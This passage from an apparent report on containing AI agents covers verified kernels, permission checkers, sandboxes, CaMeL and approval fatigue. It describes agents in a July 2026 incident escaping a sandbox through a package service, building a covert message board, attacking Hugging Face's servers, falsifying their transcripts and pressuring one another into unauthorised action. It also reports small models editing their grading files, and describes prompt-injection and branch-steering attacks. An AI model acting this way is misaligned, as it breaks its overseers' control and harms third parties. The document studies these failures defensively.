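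Omissions are most likely in the third step. Schneider points out that a rule against sending messages works only if it covers every way of sending one, including those "buried deep within the bowels of the target". He recommends deriving the formal rule's consequences, testing it on particular scenarios or building a prototype. These methods can reveal mistakes, but nobody can prove that a company has thought of every harm.

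Even a core that enforces the finished rule perfectly will block some harmless deletions and allow some harmful actions. A mathematical proof that the core follows the rule doesn't reduce either kind of error.

### seL4: proving that code follows its specification

Once the rule is precise, engineers can try to prove that the code obeys it. The best-known example is seL4, the microkernel whose isolation could keep an agent away from its permission checker. The seL4 project describes several linked results:

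- **The C code follows the specification.** It does exactly what the specification describes and nothing more.
- **The machine code follows the C code.** The company therefore doesn't have to trust the compiler, the program that translates one into the other.
- **The specification enforces isolation.** A program cannot change another's data without permission, interfere with its access to resources or learn its information without authorisation.

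The machine code does only what the specification allows, so the isolation proved for the specification also applies to the running kernel. Some processors and configurations lack some of these proofs.

According to Trustworthy Systems, the research group behind the original proof, an early version of the kernel had 8,700 lines of C and 600 lines of assembly code, which is written directly in the processor's instructions. The proof covered 7,500 lines of the C code and was about 200,000 lines long, or roughly 27 lines for each line of verified code. People wrote it by hand, and a program called Isabelle checked it.

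Designing, building and verifying the kernel took about 25 person-years, or 300 verified lines per person-year, although much of the work produced tools and methods that later projects can reuse. About twelve of the 25 person-years went into verifying the kernel itself.

The project reports finding no functional correctness defects in the verified code since it finished the proof in 2009, despite frequent testing and more than a decade of use. In the same period, developers found small defects in every class of unverified code in the kernel. These are the project's reports on its own work, but the contrast is good evidence that the proof is valuable, since the verified and unverified code belong to the same kernel.

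#### What the proof assumes

seL4's *What the Proofs Assume* lists the conditions that the proof itself doesn't establish. The main ones are:

- The assembly code and the code that starts the kernel are correct.
- The processor works as the mathematical model describes, and nobody has tampered with it.
- Devices that can write directly to memory do not misbehave. A network card with a faulty driver could otherwise overwrite the kernel.
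- Secrets can leak only through channels that the model includes. It leaves out timing, so the proof does not rule out timing leaks.

The kernel also has to be set up correctly. If the company's configuration lets the agent write to the permission checker's memory, seL4 will allow it. For some configurations, the project's tools can prove that the system starts with the permissions its developers intended.

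Neither the machine-checked function in the Unfireable Safety Kernel nor Exo's induction proof establishes that the permitted actions are safe, so the permission checker still needs its own proof.

#### Can AI write the proofs?

Writing proofs is a promising task for AI because the model doesn't have to be trustworthy. Isabelle checks every step and rejects mistaken proofs. People still have to check the specification and the statement of each theorem, since a valid proof of the wrong statement is no help.

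*Towards Real-World Industrial-Scale Verification* (2026) applies language models to proofs about seL4. *PROMISE* (2026) runs tests on 223 theorems from the seL4 project with three models, including GPT-4.1, and counts a proof as successful only if Isabelle can replay it. In an example from *Neuro-Symbolic Proof Generation for Scaling Systems Software Verification* (2026), two reasoning models identified a theorem as coming from seL4 but could not correctly use a standard proof command from that project, even after several rounds of feedback with Isabelle's error messages.

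Failure to prove one theorem is weak evidence about AI proof tools in general, and GPT-4.1 was well behind the best models by late 2026. But even a high success rate on separate theorems wouldn't show how much work AI would save in verifying a whole kernel, because engineers also have to write the specification, decide which intermediate results to prove and repair the proof when the code changes. AI may well reduce the 25 person-years substantially, but these papers don't establish by how much.

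### Governed Individuation: a fixed checker for a learning agent

When an agent keeps learning, a proof about fixed code is useful only if the learning cannot affect that code. *Governed Individuation* (Qin, Luan and colleagues, 2026) uses this separation to prove a limit on what a learning agent can do. The design fixes the agent's authority at startup and records a hash of it, so anyone can later check that it hasn't changed. The agent's memory, skills and weights may change freely, but adding to its authority requires the operator's signature.

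The checker looks at the effects of an action, such as reading a secret or changing a test, and ignores the name the agent gives it. The operator's list of permitted effects is called the ceiling, ℓ. For each proposed action, the checker estimates the most the action could do and allows it only if that estimate stays within the ceiling.

The theorem concerns a run with *n* checks:

Pr(at least one executed action exceeds ℓ) ≤ δ_A(n) + δ_impl + δ_hash

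The first term, δ_A(n), is the greatest chance that the checker underestimates at least one action during the run. The second covers ways around the checker or bugs in its code, and the third covers forgery of the fixed settings. The proof is short:

1. The agent can choose what to propose but cannot change the ceiling or the checker.
2. Every action it carries out has passed the checker, so the estimated effects were within the ceiling.
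3. If the estimate was correct, the real effects were within the ceiling too.
4. A forbidden effect therefore requires a wrong estimate, a failure of the implementation or a forgery. The chance that at least one of these happens is no greater than the sum of their separate chances.

The formula doesn't include anything the agent has learned. An agent that learns a completely mistaken idea of what is allowed may waste time on refused requests, but it gains no additional authority.

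Permitted actions can combine into a forbidden one. For example, the ceiling might allow the agent to read a secret and to use the network, but not to send the secret over the network. A checker that only adds up the effects of each action would allow the combination. Qin and colleagues therefore treat the flow of secret data to the network as a separate effect, which the checker must check for in every combined program.

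#### The measured false-allow rate

Qin and colleagues tested four checkers against 32 attempts to cause a forbidden effect. The attempts had four aims: changing the file that grades the agent, reading a secret, changing the policy and altering the log. For each aim, the researchers used eight methods, such as giving the action a harmless label or reaching a file through another name.

| Checker | False allows | Rate |
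|---|---|---|
| Looks at the action's name and stated purpose | 24 of 32 | 75% |
| Searches for forbidden text | 16 of 32 | 50% |
| Works out which file the action names | 8 of 32 | 25% |
| Also watches which file the program opens | 0 of 32 | 0% |

In the eight attempts that got past the third checker, the program eventually opened a different file from the one named in the request. Watching the program as it runs removes this difference, which explains the large improvement.

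The zero is much weaker evidence about attacks outside the test. If the attempts were a random sample of all possible attacks, a checker with a true false-allow rate of 9% would still have about a 5% chance of stopping all 32. Each checker's results were also the same for all four aims, so the test may amount to only eight separate attempts. In that case, a checker with a true rate of 31% would have the same chance of a perfect score. The tested version monitors files opened within a single process and would need to be extended to cover other programs the agent starts.

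In a separate test, small language models had to repair faulty code. Without the checker, each model tried to edit the file that graded it in all 12 runs of its hardest task. With the checker, no forbidden edit took effect. This shows why a checker is needed even when nobody has told the agent to cheat. However, these models were poor at cheating and didn't search for clever ways past the checker.

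Qin and colleagues say that they haven't built a reliable checker for every action an agent might take, and that the problem has no general solution. They also claim that the problem no longer gets harder as the agent becomes more capable, which goes too far. The theorem applies to any agent, so δ_A(n) has to account for the best attacker as well as the average one. If the checker has one flaw and the agent knows how to use it, δ_A(n) is 1 and the theorem gives no guarantee. A more capable agent is more likely to find the flaw, even though the checker is the same.

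### How small error rates add up

Suppose a checker wrongly allows one harmful attempt in 10,000, and each attempt is independent of the others. The chance that it stops a single attempt is 0.9999. The chance that it stops all of *n* attempts is 0.9999ⁿ, so the chance of at least one false allow is

1 − 0.9999ⁿ

| Harmful attempts | Chance of at least one false allow |
|---|---|
| 10 | 0.1% |
| 100 | 1.0% |
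| 1,000 | 9.5% |
| 10,000 | 63.2% |
| 50,000 | 99.3% |

A checker that is right 99.99% of the time is more likely than not to fail at least once in 10,000 attempts. To keep the chance of any failure below 1% over the same number of attempts, the checker would need an error rate of about one in a million.

Real attempts are rarely independent. Repeating a request that a fixed rule has refused gains nothing, but an opponent who learns from refusals can do much better than the table suggests. Suppose a harmful request has four features with ten possible values each, and only one of the 10,000 combinations gets through. Trying them in random order takes about 5,000 attempts on average. If each refusal reveals whether a particular feature was right, the opponent can work out one feature at a time, in at most 40 attempts.

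The company can reduce this risk by limiting the number of attempts as well as the error rate. If the core stops the agent after ten refused requests and waits for an engineer, the chance of a false allow in ten independent attempts is 0.1%. The limit has to apply to all copies of the agent together, since 1,000 copies with ten attempts each would have 10,000 attempts. The count also has to survive a restart, or the agent could reset it by crashing. A limit doesn't help against an opponent who can practise on a private copy of the checker and then submit a request that works the first time.

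## How do protected cores fail?

A protected core has failed when something happens that its guarantee was supposed to rule out. There are six main kinds of failure:

1. **A fault in the core.** The core contains a mistake that the agent can exploit.
2. **A route around the core.** An action takes effect without passing the check.
3. **Trusted software outside the boundary.** Another program acts on something the agent produced.
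4. **Permitted actions that add up to harm.** The core correctly allows each step, but the steps together do damage.
5. **False information.** The core applies the right rule to the wrong facts.
6. **The people who hold the keys.** Someone with authority over the core makes a mistake or abuses it.

An incident in July 2026 involved nearly all of them.

### OpenAI and Hugging Face

OpenAI was measuring how well its models could break into software. Its test, ExploitGym, gives an agent a program with a specified flaw and asks the agent to use that flaw to retrieve a piece of data called the flag. OpenAI ran the test without some of its usual safeguards because they would have hidden what the models could do.

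Each agent worked in its own container, and OpenAI intended to isolate the agents from the internet and from each other. But the agents had to install software packages, so OpenAI gave them access to Artifactory, a package service that ran on OpenAI's own machines and could fetch packages from the internet. This made Artifactory part of the trusted computing base, although it wasn't built for that role. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) note in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that Artifactory isn't explicitly designed to stop its users from communicating through it.

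According to OpenAI's technical report, in May an agent that needed a missing file left a note in Artifactory asking for it. Other agents found such notes and added their own, and the notes became a message board. By 26 May, agents had used a flaw in Artifactory to reach the internet, and a month later they gained administrator rights over Artifactory. On 4 July their activity crashed it. OpenAI took it offline, revoked the agents' credentials, blocked the flaws it knew about and resumed testing on 7 July. By the next day, agents had found another way onto the internet and built a new message board.

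Over the next five days, about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. They ran code on 41 of its servers and downloaded four private code repositories. Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on 16 July. OpenAI linked the break-in to its own agents on 20 July, after an alert about unusual activity on its internal systems.

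Many of the agents had tasks that may have had no solution. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that its models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and that 93% of the tasks discussed on the board were among those 198. OpenAI says the agents' main motive was to look up answers, while Wijk and colleagues think the agents mostly wanted to learn how the scoring program worked. The agents could already produce the flags, but believed the program would also check how they had obtained them. The program didn't check this, so the attack could not have improved their scores.

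Most of this account rests on OpenAI's own investigation. Wijk and Cotra work for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, and Greenblatt works for Redwood Research, which studies AI safety. The three spent six days at OpenAI and examined about 1,300 transcripts. Because the transcripts were so long, the investigators left much of the analysis to AI tools they call "often-unreliable". They did not investigate the events in May or OpenAI's response. James Mickens, a computer scientist interviewed in Harvard Gazette's *When AI goes rogue* (2026), considers the companies' explanations of such incidents plausible but hard for outsiders to verify.

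### Faults in the core and routes around it

The agents' escape onto the internet fits either of the first two kinds of failure, depending on what counts as the core. On 9 July, an agent tried to connect to the internet directly, and OpenAI's outbound network controls blocked it. It then got out through Artifactory. The agent went around the core if the core was only the network controls, but exploited a fault in the core if that included Artifactory. The second description is more useful to a designer because it shows that safety depended on a large, general-purpose product.

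Developers usually keep the core small enough that reviewers can find most faults first, and repair the faults that are found. Repairs leave undiscovered faults in place. OpenAI's repairs in early July lasted about a day. Protection built into the processor has the same limit, as flaws in trusted execution environments show.

OpenAI concludes that no single control should be assumed fully robust, and recommends several independent ones. If two controls each fail against one attack in 100, and their failures are independent, both fail against only one in 10,000. But if both depend on the same operating system kernel, an attacker who knows of a flaw in that kernel could use it to defeat both, so the second control would add little protection against that attacker.

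The remedy for a route around the core is to close it. On 20 July, OpenAI blocked all outbound network access from these research containers and later removed Artifactory from them. But agents usually need something from outside, so openings tend to return, and it is hard to be sure that every route has been found. In late September, OpenAI paused further training runs of its latest internal model after an agent used the internet's domain name system to reach an outside chatbot (Green, 2026, *Is sandboxing sufficient to contain rogue agents?*). Narasimha's design for Kubernetes leaves a similar opening.

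### Software that trusts what the agent produces

The attack on Hugging Face depended heavily on software outside any sandbox. Hugging Face's servers automatically process datasets that users upload. The agents uploaded datasets that exploited flaws in this processing, first to obtain credentials and then to run commands. An agent's own container could stay intact throughout, because the exploits ran on Hugging Face's servers.

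Something similar could have happened inside OpenAI, where an agent replaced a trusted software image in Artifactory's store with one it controlled. Later tests might have loaded and run the altered image, but OpenAI found no evidence that any did.

This failure also affects ordinary coding agents. An agent may have permission to write files in a project folder but not to run programs outside its sandbox. If the user's code editor reads a configuration file from that folder and runs the commands in it, the agent can get a command run outside the sandbox by writing it to that file. NVIDIA's *Practical Security Guidance for Sandboxing Agentic Workflows and Managing Execution Risk* therefore advises blocking agents from writing to configuration files anywhere, and recommends putting the whole editor, along with everything it starts, inside the sandbox.

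Ziv Karliner, head of the security company Pillar Security, argues in a column for SC Media that the boundary must include every system that can receive, trust or act on an agent's output. This is the right principle, but a company can apply it only to systems it controls. OpenAI, for example, could not have put Hugging Face's servers inside its own boundary. If an agent can send files to other organisations, its operator can check what leaves but cannot make the recipients handle it safely.

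### Permitted actions that add up to harm

The agents created the message board using only operations they were allowed to perform. OpenAI had given many agents the same credential for fetching packages, and in May the agents used it to leave notes. In July, they put messages in the names of folders, which they could create with the minimal permissions needed to install packages. Together, these operations defeated the separation between agents, so an agent that discovered a flaw could tell hundreds of others about it.

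One remedy is to narrow permissions. CoSAI, an industry coalition on AI security, describes a gym agent whose permissions specified which service it could call but not whose reservation it could act on. Adding the customer's identity to the permissions would fix that. For the message board, OpenAI could have given each agent its own copy of the package service. But it launched tens of thousands of agents, so this would have required a very different system.

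Another remedy is to judge sequences of actions. The running total that stops the cloud agent from spending more than $500 a day is a simple example. *17,600 Actions*, from the container software company Docker, recommends checking sequences and bursts of activity against policy and expected behaviour, and comparing activity across tools. The core then has to keep a shared record for all agents, because each agent's history may look harmless on its own.

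Somebody also has to define which sequences of actions are harmful. A rule against spending more than $500 in a day is precise, but a rule against agents coordinating isn't, since agents that install the same package at the same time may just have similar tasks. A broad definition would stop a lot of legitimate work, while a narrow one would miss methods its author hadn't thought of.

### Deciding on false information

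The agents in the July incident also worked on falsifying the records of their own actions to deceive the scoring check that they wrongly believed existed. They developed a way to make a transcript show one command when a different one had run. Wijk and colleagues found small-scale falsification in about 7% of the transcripts they evaluated. If a core had based its decisions on those transcripts, it could have approved a command that never ran and missed the one that did.

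Agents misled each other too. One agent was reluctant to run code on Hugging Face's systems because nobody had authorised it. Another agent then wrote "GO" on the message board and set a six-minute deadline. The first agent treated this as authorisation and ran the code. A core that accepted only signed permissions would have ignored the message.

The main remedy is for the core to collect its own facts from places the agent cannot write to. This protects the core against forged records but not against honest mistakes. A car's sensor can miss an obstacle without any tampering, and in Infinity Machine the agents obtained undeserved grades from graders they could not edit. Some facts come from people, and if an engineer's ticket names the wrong disk, the core may authorise deleting that disk.

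### The people who hold the keys

OpenAI's staff had several chances to stop the agents before July. An internal team noticed the message board and the forbidden internet access in late May. On 27 June, a monitoring tool raised an alarm about scanning inside the research network. Responders traced it to ExploitGym and found that agents were using Artifactory both as a message board and as a way into other systems. However, the on-call staff advised that stopping the run was unnecessary. The leaders who handled the crash a week later did not realise how important the message board was.

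A reliable stop control would not have helped on 27 June, because the people in charge had decided not to use it. IANS's *OpenAI's Postmortem Recasts the Hugging Face Breach as an Incident Response Failure* (2026) emphasises this side of the incident, citing gaps in monitoring and governance.

OpenAI has since written clearer rules about who must respond to an alert, who can stop a run and who can approve restarting it. For the most severe alerts, responders should pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. The human response therefore fails closed, since an unresolved alarm leads to a stop. But agents can do a lot in 30 minutes, and OpenAI is working towards automatic shutdown for severe cases. That would remove the delay, but the shutdown system would then need protection from the agents as well.

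Ordinary users can also weaken protections through the permissions they grant. Engadget's *Don't let the adorable AI agents fool you* describes how Matt Robb, a technology YouTuber, asked Meta's personal agent, Muse, to help him sell things online. The agent sent his home address to everyone who made an offer. Robb had expected it to ask him each time, but he had chosen "allow always" instead of "allow one time". NVIDIA recommends fresh approval for every action that would otherwise break the isolation rules, though frequent requests also encourage the careless approvals seen with Claude Code.

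Deliberate abuse needs a different remedy, such as the two signatures required to update the cloud company's core. Two people can still collude, or one can sign whatever the other proposes, and an outside log would usually expose this only after the harm was done.

### What else OpenAI changed

OpenAI has also moved this research work into small virtual machines. It is building network controls meant to prevent a breach of one service from giving access to the internet or other internal networks. It is also investing in continuous simulated attacks on these barriers by its own models.

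OpenAI also expanded its use of chain-of-thought monitoring, in which software reads a model's written reasoning for signs of misbehaviour. It already used this in many training runs, but not in the July tests. It now requires monitoring for training and tests in which a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol uses tools. OpenAI estimates that its current monitor would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. The estimate may be optimistic, because OpenAI improved the monitor's detection of such behaviour after learning what had happened. An alert also has to lead to action, and the alert on 27 June did not.

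OpenAI is also training its models to stop safely when a task is impossible and to distrust instructions from unauthorised agents. In a test it designed after the incident, ChatGPT's normal instructions and harness reduced the models' tendency to compromise infrastructure by a factor of more than 100. This makes attacks rarer but doesn't strengthen the boundary. If one agent in 10,000 still attacks and can share what it finds, the others may be able to use those findings without discovering anything themselves.

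### Is isolation itself the problem?

Matthew Green, a cryptographer at Johns Hopkins University, describes his post on the incident as an attempt to referee other people's arguments. He criticizes OpenAI's security work, writing that the company ignored the warning in May and later rebuilt Artifactory without fixing a weeks-old flaw in the Linux kernel beneath it.

But Green also identifies a danger that better-built sandboxes would not remove. In a passage quoted by Willison (2026), a programmer who writes about sandboxing, Green points out that agents in separate sandboxes left each other instructions in a shared package store, which changed what the recipients did. He then asks readers to imagine people's personal agents doing the same through e-mail, Slack or shared documents. He argues that this would provide everything needed for a worm, a harmful program that spreads itself from one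 system to the next. OpenAI's researchers have shown that models will pass on instructions that copy themselves, although Green has not seen this happen outside research.

A sandbox can limit what an agent does after it reads a harmful message, but it cannot keep the message out if the agent's job includes reading messages. Harmful instructions could therefore spread from agent to agent through the permitted channel even if every sandbox works perfectly.

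The opposing view is that OpenAI's sandbox was simply poor. On 22 July, well before Green's post, the security specialist Thomas Ptacek argued that even a freely available model from 2025, with suitable software around it, could have escaped in this way and broken into most networks. He thought the incident was surprising only to people who assumed that OpenAI had "sounder sandboxes". TechRadar's *The AI escape is a red herring*, a column by the head of the software company Coder, likewise argues that events would have gone very differently with a properly configured sandbox.

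There is good evidence for this view. Many agents shared one credential, their package service had access to the internet, and the kernel had a publicly known flaw. Anthropic's incidents fit it even better. Anthropic reviewed 141,006 test runs and found six in which Claude had reached the real systems of outside organisations. A misunderstanding between Anthropic and a partner had left the internet connection open, so Claude didn't have to break out.

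OpenAI says it had tested and validated its sandbox, and several of the flaws the agents used were previously unknown, so no checklist could have included them. A stricter design could still have made some of them harmless, because an agent that takes over a package service doesn't gain internet access if the service has none. The July incident therefore shows that this sandbox was inadequate, but it is much weaker evidence about the best sandbox engineers could build.

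A fair test would need to meet several conditions:

- **Experts approve the configuration in advance.** Otherwise, people can blame any escape on a configuration mistake afterwards.
- **The agents can do useful work.** A sandbox with no openings is easier to defend, but it doesn't show whether engineers can contain an agent that needs packages or e-mail.
- **Several models of different ability face the same sandbox.** Each model needs many separate runs, with no way to share discoveries between them.
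- **Investigators classify the cause of every escape.** They distinguish known, avoidable weaknesses from new flaws in components that were set up correctly.

If escapes became rare in well-configured sandboxes and stayed rare as models improved, the problem would be configuration. It would be isolation itself if even the best sandboxes failed, and failed more often with more capable models. The July incident doesn't allow this comparison because it involved only one environment, and because agents that share their discoveries don't count as separate attempts.

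Coder's chief executive favours a public rating system that could help with the first condition. It divides a sandbox into seven layers, such as the network and credentials, and scores the strength of each from 0 to 4. For example, a restriction that a program can ignore scores 1, and one that the kernel enforces irreversibly scores 3. The scores are based on the type of barrier, so the kernel restriction would score 3 even if the kernel had an undiscovered flaw.

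To test Green's concern, researchers would have to put agents in separate, secure sandboxes, connect them through ordinary e-mail or documents, and measure how far a planted instruction spreads. Counting sandbox escapes would miss this spread, because the instruction can pass between agents without any of them escaping.

### Why a more capable model strains the same boundary

When a company installs a more capable model, flaws that were too hard for the old model to exploit may start to matter, even if the boundary hasn't changed. A more capable agent can follow longer chains of steps, keep trying for longer and make better use of other agents' discoveries. An agent can also combine flaws that seem harmless separately. If a boundary has 20 minor flaws, none of which allows an escape on its own, they form 190 pairs and 1,140 groups of three. A reviewer who assesses each flaw separately could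 miss a dangerous combination.

*Using a VM to Contain an AI Agent* (Schneier, 2026) endorses a security researcher's conclusion that an off-the-shelf virtual machine can no longer contain a modern agent with strong hacking skills.

Capable models can also help defenders, as OpenAI hopes its simulated attacks will show. Defenders can read all the source code and fix the flaws they find, but an attacker may need only one serious flaw that they missed. Companies also tend to give better agents more access, which increases the potential damage. Anthropic says it now routinely gives Claude enough access to take down an internal service, which the company would have refused to do a year earlier.

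A boundary test therefore provides evidence only about models roughly as capable as the one tested. Karliner recommends repeating the relevant tests whenever the model, its tools or its permissions change significantly. A company that upgrades its cloud agent should repeat them even if the core has not changed.

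## What does a protected core cost in speed, flexibility and usefulness?

A protected core delays each action, blocks some safe actions, makes the system slower to change, and takes engineers time to build and check. Each of these problems needs a different remedy. For example, a faster processor shortens the delay but doesn't stop the core from blocking a repair that a web shop needs.

### Delay per action

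Looking up a request in a list takes almost no time. Most of the delay researchers have measured comes from isolating the software, especially with confidential computing, which runs it inside trusted execution environments.

Large models run on graphics processors, which can now join the protected environment. The system then has to encrypt data travelling between them and the main processor. *Confidential LLM Inference* (Chrapek and Copik, 2025) and *Benchmarking Confidential GPU Inference on NVIDIA H100 under Intel TDX* (Wang, Waqas and Smith, 2026) measured how much this slows models on Nvidia's H100 chip. Asad and Grunseid (2026) tested the newer B200 in *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*. They work at Confidential.ai, which has an interest in reporting a small slowdown.

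Other researchers measured whole agents. *Trusted AI Agents in the Cloud* (2025) presents Omega, which runs several agents in one confidential virtual machine. In *AgenTEE*, Abdollahi, Al Sadi and colleagues (2026) put an agent, its model and its applications into separate confidential virtual machines on a small development board. *Enforcing Accountable Disclosure in Confidential AI* (2026) presents CORDE, which records all of an agent's outgoing data before sending it.

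| Source | What ran | Compared with | Slowdown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chrapek and Copik | Models on an H100 | Same chip, unprotected | 4–8% |
| Wang and colleagues | Models on an H100 | Same chip, unprotected | 15–17% |
| Asad and Grunseid | Models on B200s, well configured | Same chips, unprotected | 1–3% |
| Asad and Grunseid | Models on B200s, standard software | Same chips, unprotected | 30–40% |
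| Asad and Grunseid | Training on eight B200s | Same chips, unprotected | 10–13% |
| *Trusted AI Agents in the Cloud* | Agents in Omega | Ordinary virtual machines | 7% |
| *Trusted AI Agents in the Cloud* | Agents in Omega | Containers | 36% |
| Abdollahi and colleagues | Agents in AgenTEE | Ordinary processes | Under 5.15% |
| *Enforcing Accountable Disclosure in Confidential AI* | Agents in CORDE | Same confidential setup, no record | 0.44% |

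(Wang and colleagues report losses of 17.7% and 21.1%, but they divide by the slower speed. Dividing by the ordinary speed gives the figures in the table.)

Configuration explains much of the range. Asad and Grunseid found that handing one job to the B200 took about 3.5 microseconds in ordinary mode and 15.7 in confidential mode. The serving program vLLM hands over about 185 jobs for each step of generating text, so the extra 12 microseconds per job should add about 2.2 milliseconds. They measured an increase of 2.28 milliseconds, on steps that normally took 4.51. Handing over all of a step's jobs at once removes most of this delay, and in a simplified test it cut the slowdown from 141% to 4%. Training stays slower because the eight chips constantly exchange encrypted data.

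An average can also understate delays on a busy server. With 32 requests in progress, the larger of the two models that Wang and colleagues tested took a median of 20.8 seconds to produce its first word in confidential mode and 2.9 seconds in ordinary mode, because the confidential server had already reached its limit. They suggest reserving 15–25% extra capacity. On the H200 chip, *EnclaveX* reports that the penalty is highest for short inputs and small batches.

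Startup also takes longer. Attestation takes Omega about 8 seconds for the platform, 16 for the model and 2 for the agent, though it can reuse the results.

These delays and Airlock's 7–11% are tolerable for most agents, because an agent spends most of its time waiting for its model. In CORDE, each record took 43 milliseconds on average, which added 0.8 seconds to a task of two and a half minutes. The agent made the same tool calls as before.

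A 43-millisecond delay can be far too long in a control loop. The network that balanced the pendulum had to send a command every 4 milliseconds, so it would miss ten commands during the delay. A car at 20 m/s travels 0.9 metres in 43 milliseconds and would need that much more braking margin. When 256 programs used CORDE's log at once, 5% of the records took longer than 399 milliseconds, enough time for the car to travel 8 metres.

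The designer of a control loop also has to plan for the core's slowest response, whereas an agent's user mostly notices the average. The Unfireable Safety Kernel's slowest 1% of responses took about half a second or more on one machine. That delay hardly matters when an agent restarts a server, but it would make the kernel useless for steering a vehicle. A vehicle's core therefore has to run close to the motors, with a known upper limit on its computing time. It can send its records to a remote log afterwards, but it may lose the last few in a crash.

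### Safe actions refused

If a core wrongly refuses a share *p* of safe actions, and its errors are independent, the chance that a task of *n* safe actions meets no false refusal is

(1 − p)ⁿ

| False-refusal rate | 10 actions | 100 actions | 1,000 actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 90% | 37% | Under 0.01% |
| 0.4% | 96% | 67% | 2% |
| 0.1% | 99% | 90% | 37% |

A core that wrongly refuses 1% of safe actions will interrupt most tasks of 100 actions. For a task of 1,000 actions to have a 90% chance of running without a false refusal, the core can wrongly refuse at most about one safe action in 9,500.

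Real refusals cluster more than this. If a rule mistakenly forbids restarting the payment server, every task that needs the restart fails, and other tasks are unaffected. The average refusal rate is then a poor predictor of whether a particular task will fail.

How much a refusal disrupts an agent's work depends on what the agent does next. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a setting in which a language model, instead of the user, decides whether Claude Code may take a risky action. The model wrongly blocked 0.4% of 10,000 real tool calls by Anthropic's employees. The agent receives the reason for a refusal and usually finds another way, so a mistake normally leads to one retry. After three refusals in a row, or 20 in a session, the program turns to the user.

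Reducing false refusals can increase false allows. Auto mode's quick first check, used alone, blocked 8.5% of ordinary calls and missed 6.6% of 52 real actions in which Claude had gone beyond what its user wanted. Adding a slower second check cut false refusals to 0.4% but raised the share of missed actions to 17%. With only 52 cases, the true miss rate with both checks could plausibly be anywhere from about 8% to 30%.

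Refusing some actions can also help an agent finish its work. *Trusted AI Agents in the Cloud* tests fixed policies that limit which files, addresses and tools an agent may use. With one model, the agent completed 99% of its tasks under normal conditions and 71.2% when attackers planted text to divert it. With the policies in force, it completed 81% under attack. The policies blocked every attack, though one type required the user's help. But blocking a bad action doesn't restore a plan that the planted text has already disrupted.

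### CaMeL: planning before reading

CaMeL, which Debenedetti, Shumailov and colleagues introduced in 2025, protects the plan by making the agent write it before it reads anything untrusted. *SPA* (2026) and Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026), in *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, describe how it works:

1. **Plan.** A planning model sees only the user's request and trusted descriptions of the tools. It writes a short program that carries out the task.
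2. **Run.** An interpreter runs the program and calls the tools. The planning model never sees what the tools return.
3. **Read.** When the program has to interpret an e-mail or a document, it passes the text to a second, quarantined model that has no tools. The answer becomes a value in the program.
4. **Check.** The interpreter tracks which data each value came from. Before every tool call, it checks a policy, for example that private data may go only to people with permission to read it.

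Suppose the user asks the system to summarise some meeting notes and send the summary to Julie. The program reads the notes, has the quarantined model summarise them and sends her the result. If the notes contain an instruction to send a copy to a stranger, that instruction may distort the summary, but the quarantined model can't add another e-mail to the program.

This guarantee is called control-flow integrity. The agent can make only the tool calls its plan allows, in the order and under the conditions the plan sets. Untrusted data can still influence which branch of the plan the program takes. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026) calls an attack on this choice "branch steering". For example, an attacker might alter a web page so that the program follows a branch the planner intended for a different situation.

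Untrusted data can also change the values that the plan uses. In an example from *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (2026), a plan has the quarantined model answer an outsider's e-mail using the user's private notes. Text in the e-mail makes the model quote the notes in its reply, which the plan then sends. A policy can prevent the leak by treating everything computed from the notes as private, but it then blocks every legitimate reply too, because those also use the notes. Tuning can't remove these false refusals as long as the policy is based only on where data came from.

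A protected planner also has more difficulty with tasks in which the next step depends on something the agent hasn't read yet. "Send Julie a summary" is easy to plan in advance, but "Find out why web-3 keeps crashing" is much harder, because each log entry may lead to a different next step and the planner has to provide a branch for each possibility without seeing the logs.

Peters-Gill and colleagues describe CaMeL's loss of completed tasks as comparatively modest on AgentDojo, a benchmark for prompt injection. CaMeL was also substantially more secure on it than simpler defenses, such as marking untrusted text or filtering the tools. Their tests of an extended version with five models suggest that the loss shrinks as models improve and is modest for the strongest ones. This makes sense, since a better planner can anticipate more cases. Shumailov worked on both this paper and the original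 CaMeL paper, so this one isn't an independent check.

They also found that the guarantee can fail when several agents work together, even if each uses CaMeL. In their demonstration, one agent fetched job applications from a database that contained a planted instruction. A coordinating agent had the applications summarised and put the summary into its request to a third agent, which sends messages. The third agent treated the whole request as coming from its user, so its planner read the planted instruction and planned an extra e-mail to an outside address.

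The extended version, multi-CaMeL, passes trusted instructions and untrusted data between agents through separate channels. In the researchers' benchmark, attacks succeeded 12.9% of the time without CaMeL, 0.2% with CaMeL on each agent and 0.0% with multi-CaMeL. The flaw rarely let attacks succeed in that benchmark, but a single successful attack is enough to break a guarantee of control-flow integrity.

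### What habitual approval does to a safeguard

When a core can't determine whether an action is safe, it can request a person's approval. Anthropic earlier reported that users approved 93% of Claude Code's permission requests, and its *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) puts the figure at 97%. Most requests are probably harmless, so a high approval rate doesn't prove carelessness. But users reject 39% of Claude's proposed plans, which suggests that they review more carefully when they have a whole plan to consider.

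Anthropic also paid for an experiment with 1,053 professional testers. In each coding session, a clearly dangerous command replaced the one in an ordinary permission request. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. Auto mode blocked 89% of the same commands. Testers caught about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests.

Anthropic has a commercial reason to favour auto mode. The testers had nothing of their own to lose, so engineers protecting their company's database might do better. The fall from 17% to 5% is good evidence of habituation, though the testers who got through 50 requests may also have been the ones who clicked fastest.

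A safeguard becomes less effective when people approve requests out of habit, even if every part of it works. Suppose the engineer overseeing the cloud agent catches only 5% of dangerous requests. The core holds each deletion until it receives a genuine answer from a named engineer, then records that answer. Nothing is deleted without approval, as the core guarantees, but 19 of every 20 dangerous deletions still go ahead.

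People also switch off checks that interrupt them too often. Anthropic reports that 62% of users have at some point bypassed permissions or told Claude Code to stop asking about shell commands, and that a quarter of interactive sessions start with permission checks bypassed. False refusals and needless questions can therefore weaken security.

Auto mode relieves this pressure, but it replaces the user's approval with a language model's judgement. It missed 11% of commands chosen to be clearly dangerous, and Anthropic itself recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production systems.

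### Azure SRE Agent: a deployed compromise

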